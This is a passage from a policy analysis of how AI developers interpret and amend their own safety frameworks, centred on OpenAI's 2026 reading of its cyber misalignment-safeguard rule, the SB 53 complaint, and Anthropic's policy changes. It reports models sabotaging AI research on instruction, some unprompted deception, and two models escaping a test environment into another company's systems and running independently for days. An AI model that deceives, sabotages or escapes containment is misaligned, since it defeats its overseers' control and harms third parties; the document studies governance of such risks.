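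A table in the framework describes the risk from a High cyber model and lists the safeguards. These include protection against misuse "for external deployment" and against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging their work. Internal deployment means use by the company's own staff.

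OpenAI mentions the model's autonomy in the column about risk but not in the list of safeguards. It wrote that High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could let a model escape the controls the company relies on to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a full cyberattack without human direction.

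In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. Readers could take it to mean that every High cyber model needed the misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had. It promised to clarify this in future versions of the framework.

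### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, Fortune, 10 February 2026) reports that The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California law. The group argued that OpenAI had released a model above the High threshold without the safeguards required at that level. It added that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. The group also thought that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

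OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said that the model had gone through the full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy on indirect tests, and that the company's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that conclusion. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

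The critics have the better argument about the wording. OpenAI attached conditions to two of the safeguards, one for external deployment and one for large-scale internal deployment. Its drafters evidently knew how to limit a rule, but they did not add a condition about autonomy.

The risk column supports OpenAI's account of the rule's purpose, as does a separate list of capabilities the company was still studying. In that list, the planned response to long-range autonomy is a report on misalignment safeguards if the model also has High or Critical capability in any tracked category. OpenAI seems to have been worried about the combination. But if that entry already dealt with the combination, the cyber rule adds little on OpenAI's reading, beyond requiring safeguards of a set standard as well as a report.

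Another part of the framework makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. It lists arguments the company can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, and one is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. Lack of autonomy is therefore a way to satisfy the rule, but OpenAI treated it as a reason the rule did not apply.

To satisfy the rule, OpenAI would have had to document its evidence about autonomy, along with the limitations and remaining risk, in a Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group would have had to judge whether that was enough. OpenAI read the rule as not requiring such a report for internal deployment. It acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for one, because it checked the model's work only afterwards.

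### What OpenAI could have known earlier

The rule's meaning was already in doubt in April 2025, the month OpenAI published the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from that month, summarised the rule as the Midas Project later did, but added the word "probably". This slightly supports OpenAI's case, because a careful reader with no release to defend was also unsure. But anyone at OpenAI who read the commentary could have noticed the problem ten months before it mattered.

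OpenAI expected the rule to apply soon. In its November 2025 system card, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, it predicted that its models would cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". It could have amended the framework then, when no particular release depended on the outcome.

OpenAI may well have meant all along what it said in February. But it made the statement ten months after publishing the framework, on the day the rule first became inconvenient, and it benefited from that reading. The NRC's 1997 memorandum on spurious actuations has a similar weakness as evidence. OpenAI is in a better position to remedy this, because its framework commits it to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Minutes or drafts from early 2025 that mentioned autonomy as a condition would largely settle what OpenAI had intended.

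Whether the case is interpretive drift depends on those records. If OpenAI always intended the condition, it was applying the rule as planned but had written it badly. If not, the company changed the rule without amending it. Either way, someone made a decision and published it, which did not happen with many older interpretations.

### Could the model work alone for long enough?

OpenAI interpreted the rule so that the outcome depended on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust tests for this and no set threshold. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks.

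The evidence in the system card is mixed. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular used to test planning and recovery from errors.

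Another outside evaluator, Apollo Research, found that the model was very good at sabotaging AI research when told to. It scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Its tendency to deceive people on its own initiative remained low but not zero. Apollo noted that such gains in sabotage ability may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these.

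None of this shows that the model could have run a long attack by itself. But OpenAI handled uncertainty about cyber capability and autonomy in opposite ways. It assumed the model had reached the High threshold for cyber capability because it could not rule that out. Its tests for autonomy were weaker, yet it treated the absence of evidence that the model was autonomous as enough reason not to apply the safeguards. To be consistent, OpenAI would have had to treat the model as autonomous until better tests showed otherwise, or at least explain why this doubt deserved less caution.

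### The dispute after February

In February, a spokesman for California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the complaint appears to have followed. OpenAI (2026) then changed which document the law applied to by announcing a second framework on 28 May to explain how its practices met the new laws. The Preparedness Framework remained its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

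OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes itself as the framework California requires. Its second tier of cyber capability closely follows the High threshold, but it does not contain the disputed rule about misalignment safeguards. The framework covers "in some cases" models that OpenAI uses only internally, where the risk is that a model might get around oversight.

There is an innocent reason for a second document, since California's SB 53 covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Still, anyone repeating the Midas Project's complaint would now have to show first that the Preparedness Framework counts under SB 53. They could point out that OpenAI says the two documents "together" set out its practices, but the company could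 answer that it has named only one of them as its legal framework.

The condition about autonomy became much harder for OpenAI to rely on in July, when the company described an internal model it had built to work by itself for very long periods. The model had behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards before restoring it.

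The same month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) reports that they had operated independently for days, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His question is fair even if OpenAI was right in February, because its own interpretation required the safeguards once a High cyber model could work alone for that long.

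The incident also started an argument about the framework's higher threshold, "Critical". At that level OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach it either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a novel attack on well-defended targets after receiving only a general goal.

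Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models met the Critical threshold, but accepted that the flaws they had used might not include the most severe kind. That doubt affects only the first way of meeting the threshold. To rule out the second, OpenAI would have had to argue that the attack was not novel, that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target, or that the models had received more than a general goal. When Fortune asked whether the models were Critical, the company did not answer directly and promised a technical report.

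In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company was preparing another version and had paused its largest planned run of one type of training. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. This did not settle whether the models in the July incident had already reached that level.

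### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has changed its safety rules by publishing new versions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a security standard meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic narrowed this standard in May 2025, about a week before first applying it to a model. The new version no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had or could get access to systems that process the weights.

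The second change, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, was much larger. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic replaced the old structure with published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

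| Change | What happened to the text | Effect | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | New version of the policy | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Amendment |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | No change; a note in a model's system card | Misalignment safeguards apply only to autonomous models | Interpretation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Complete rewrite | Drops the pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Amendment |
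| OpenAI, May 2026 | Second framework alongside the first | A different document becomes the company's framework under SB 53 | New text; the disputed rule stays as it was |

Anthropic probably gave up more in its amendments than OpenAI did in its note. An amendment is not safer than an interpretation, and the timing in May 2025 raises the suspicion that Anthropic fitted the standard to the security it already had. But readers could compare the old and new versions and object to the difference without first having to argue about whether anything had changed.

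### What the laws provide

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that lawmakers start with mostly broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, and add more specific rules later. Their reasons include that people understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators have limited expertise. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies apply the principles. Broad principles leave a great deal to interpretation, and without that oversight companies would do nearly all of the interpreting.

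SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own framework, follow it, and review it every year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, but protects statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes the yearly review and a published changelog for material updates.

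A developer that reinterprets a rule can say that it has changed nothing, so the duty to give reasons may not apply. OpenAI published its February reading and a short explanation near the end of a system card for one model, so someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would not have seen them. US agencies can similarly issue interpretative rules without consultation, but a developer is interpreting rules it wrote for itself.

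No California agency can issue a binding interpretation of a company's framework under SB 53. The attorney general can sue for penalties, which could reach millions of dollars, and a court would then decide what the framework's wording meant. The law has no procedure for exceptions, and therefore no register or expiry dates for them. A developer has little need for exceptions because it can amend its own rules. Johnston called the law's floor low because a company can adopt almost any plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

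In the EU, the law itself contains more of the duties. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on which general-purpose models and companies the AI Act covers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission enforces these parts of the Act, so a developer that ignores its reading takes a risk, much like a reactor licensee that disregards a regulatory guide.

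The Commission has committed to reviewing the guidelines when experience, new technology or court decisions make it necessary, and it can amend or withdraw them. This is better than no commitment, but the clause sets no date for a review, so somebody has to notice a problem first, as with the "known" problems in the NRC's reviews of its guides.

The Act has something close to an exception for models that pass its computing threshold for systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Act does not require it to publish its reasons for leaving a model off the list or to reconsider that decision after a fixed time.

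Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor's opinion would not normally bind a court, but the auditor would have to decide what a developer's rules mean to check whether the developer follows them. That could expose a doubtful reading early. However, an auditor who accepts the company's current interpretation as the standard will find that the company complies. An audit at the Limerick reactor would have failed in this way, because the plant had changed the explanation of its licence to match what it was doing.

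To avoid this, auditors should start from the published text and ask for a list of every interpretation and exception the company has relied on. An audit leaves a dated record of what the auditor saw, but it does not make the exceptions expire.

### A register of interpretations

The cheapest improvement would be to require developers to record each interpretation with a date and a reason, in a public register attached to the framework. The entry should also give the question that prompted it, which is often missing from older files, and the facts that it assumes. An entry for OpenAI's February reading could look like this:

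| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 5 February 2026 |
| Question | Does a High cyber model need misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use if it lacks long-range autonomy? |
| Answer | No |
| Reason | The framework describes the risk as High cyber capability together with autonomy |
| Evidence of original intent | Drafts or minutes from before April 2025, if there are any |
| Factual assumption | GPT-5.3-Codex lacks long-range autonomy, judging by indirect tests |
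| What would disprove it | A stated test result, such as completing a multi-stage attack without help |
| Expires | At the next more capable model, or after six months |

Almost everything in the first half of this entry was already in the system card, so writing it would have taken little extra work. The second half is more demanding because it would have required OpenAI to say in advance what result would change its mind, and to renew the interpretation by July or let it lapse. OpenAI would have had difficulty renewing it for models that had worked alone for days.

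Some entries would reveal weaknesses that attackers could use. A developer could redact those details from the public register and give the full entry to a regulator or auditor. It would seldom need to hide that an interpretation exists, because that fact alone is unlikely to help an attacker.

More seriously, disclosure can hurt the company that makes it. OpenAI published its reading and faced a public accusation within five days. A company that had quietly applied the same reading might have escaped notice. If every published interpretation becomes evidence for a lawsuit, developers will publish fewer of them. A legislature could reduce this problem by treating a company more leniently if it registered a reasonable interpretation before the release, and more severely if the interpretation came to light afterwards.

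Expiry dates for interpretations suit AI better than nuclear reactors. If, for illustration, the length of task a model can complete alone doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold over the NRC's five-year interval for reviewing guides, and fourfold over the year that SB 53 allows between reviews. An interpretation that assumes limited autonomy should therefore expire when a more capable model arrives, regardless of the date. Interpretations that do not depend on capability, such as what counts as an employee, could last longer.

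ASME ended automatic expiry for its Code Cases, and a developer with many entries might renew them all without much thought. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help, though it would not stop a company determined to treat renewal as a formality.

Developers should also have people outside the company read a new rule before it takes effect. Each reader would get the text and descriptions of a few hypothetical models, without the company's preferred answers, and would write down which safeguards each model needs. If the readers disagree, the company can fix the wording before anyone relies on it. The April 2025 analysis did roughly this for OpenAI at no charge, and it used the word "probably" when interpreting the sentence that later caused trouble. Outside readers can show the company whether others will understand its rule, but they can't determine what the rule should be.

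These measures would have limited effect if they covered only interpretations, because a developer that found the register inconvenient could amend its framework or move a disputed promise into a document the law doesn't cover. Legislators would have to require the same record for amendments and dropped promises. OpenAI's changelog comes close to this for its legal framework. SB 53 also requires reasons for material changes, but a company may decide for itself that a change isn't material.

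### How far the comparison with older industries holds

Many researchers doubt that lessons from other technologies carry over to AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, much of it about weapons and treaties. The critics she cites point out that AI has uses across the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that people disagree about its risks, and that it develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts these differences but defends the comparison. She thinks a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is still informative if researchers can explain why.

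Safety engineers have had a related debate about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, and several AI developers now refer to them in their frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) support using them for AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but think AI researchers have left out much of what made the method work. Aerospace engineers build the argument from the first design until the aircraft retires, while AI researchers have concentrated on release and argue that a model is safe because tests have not found anything wrong with it.

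OpenAI's decision about autonomy has the weakness that Feakins and colleagues describe. The company made the decision for one release, based on evidence from that week. If OpenAI had treated the decision as part of a continuing argument, it would have revisited the decision whenever it trained a model to work alone for longer.

Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case mostly means gathering evidence, and that engineers have long warned against empty ones, which they call "paper safety". Greenblatt's worry applies to interpretation registers too. A company could fill one with tidy justifications for decisions it had already made for commercial reasons, as Japan's utilities did when their regulator asked them to justify ignoring long blackouts.

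The comparison fails most clearly on timescale. The fertiliser exemption lasted 23 years, long enough for people to forget or dispute what its author had meant. OpenAI's rule was ten months old when the argument began, and most of the people who wrote it were presumably still available to explain it. AI developers therefore face less risk from lost records than the older industries did, and more from facts that change while the text stays the same.

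AI developers also write the rules that they interpret, and a company can usually remove a rule it dislikes. Interpretation is therefore less important than in nuclear power, where a reactor licensee can read its licence generously but cannot rewrite it without the NRC's approval. Mistaken interpretations should also be easier to correct in AI. The NRC could not readily withdraw its approval of the valves at Byron and Braidwood, because the licensee had relied on it for years. No regulator has approved OpenAI's reading of its cyber rule, so the company would have little ground for complaint if a court or auditor rejected that reading.

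The lack of accepted tests is the hardest difference to overcome. The nuclear industry and the NRC could jointly burn cables and measure how they failed, but nobody has an equivalent test for long-range autonomy. OpenAI's framework has defined the term since April 2025, yet ten months later the company still had no threshold for it. An outside reader could have pointed out that the rule was unclear but could not have determined whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous. Until developers and governments agree on how to measure autonomy, a company that wants to release a model will largely decide for itself whether a rule that depends on autonomy applies.
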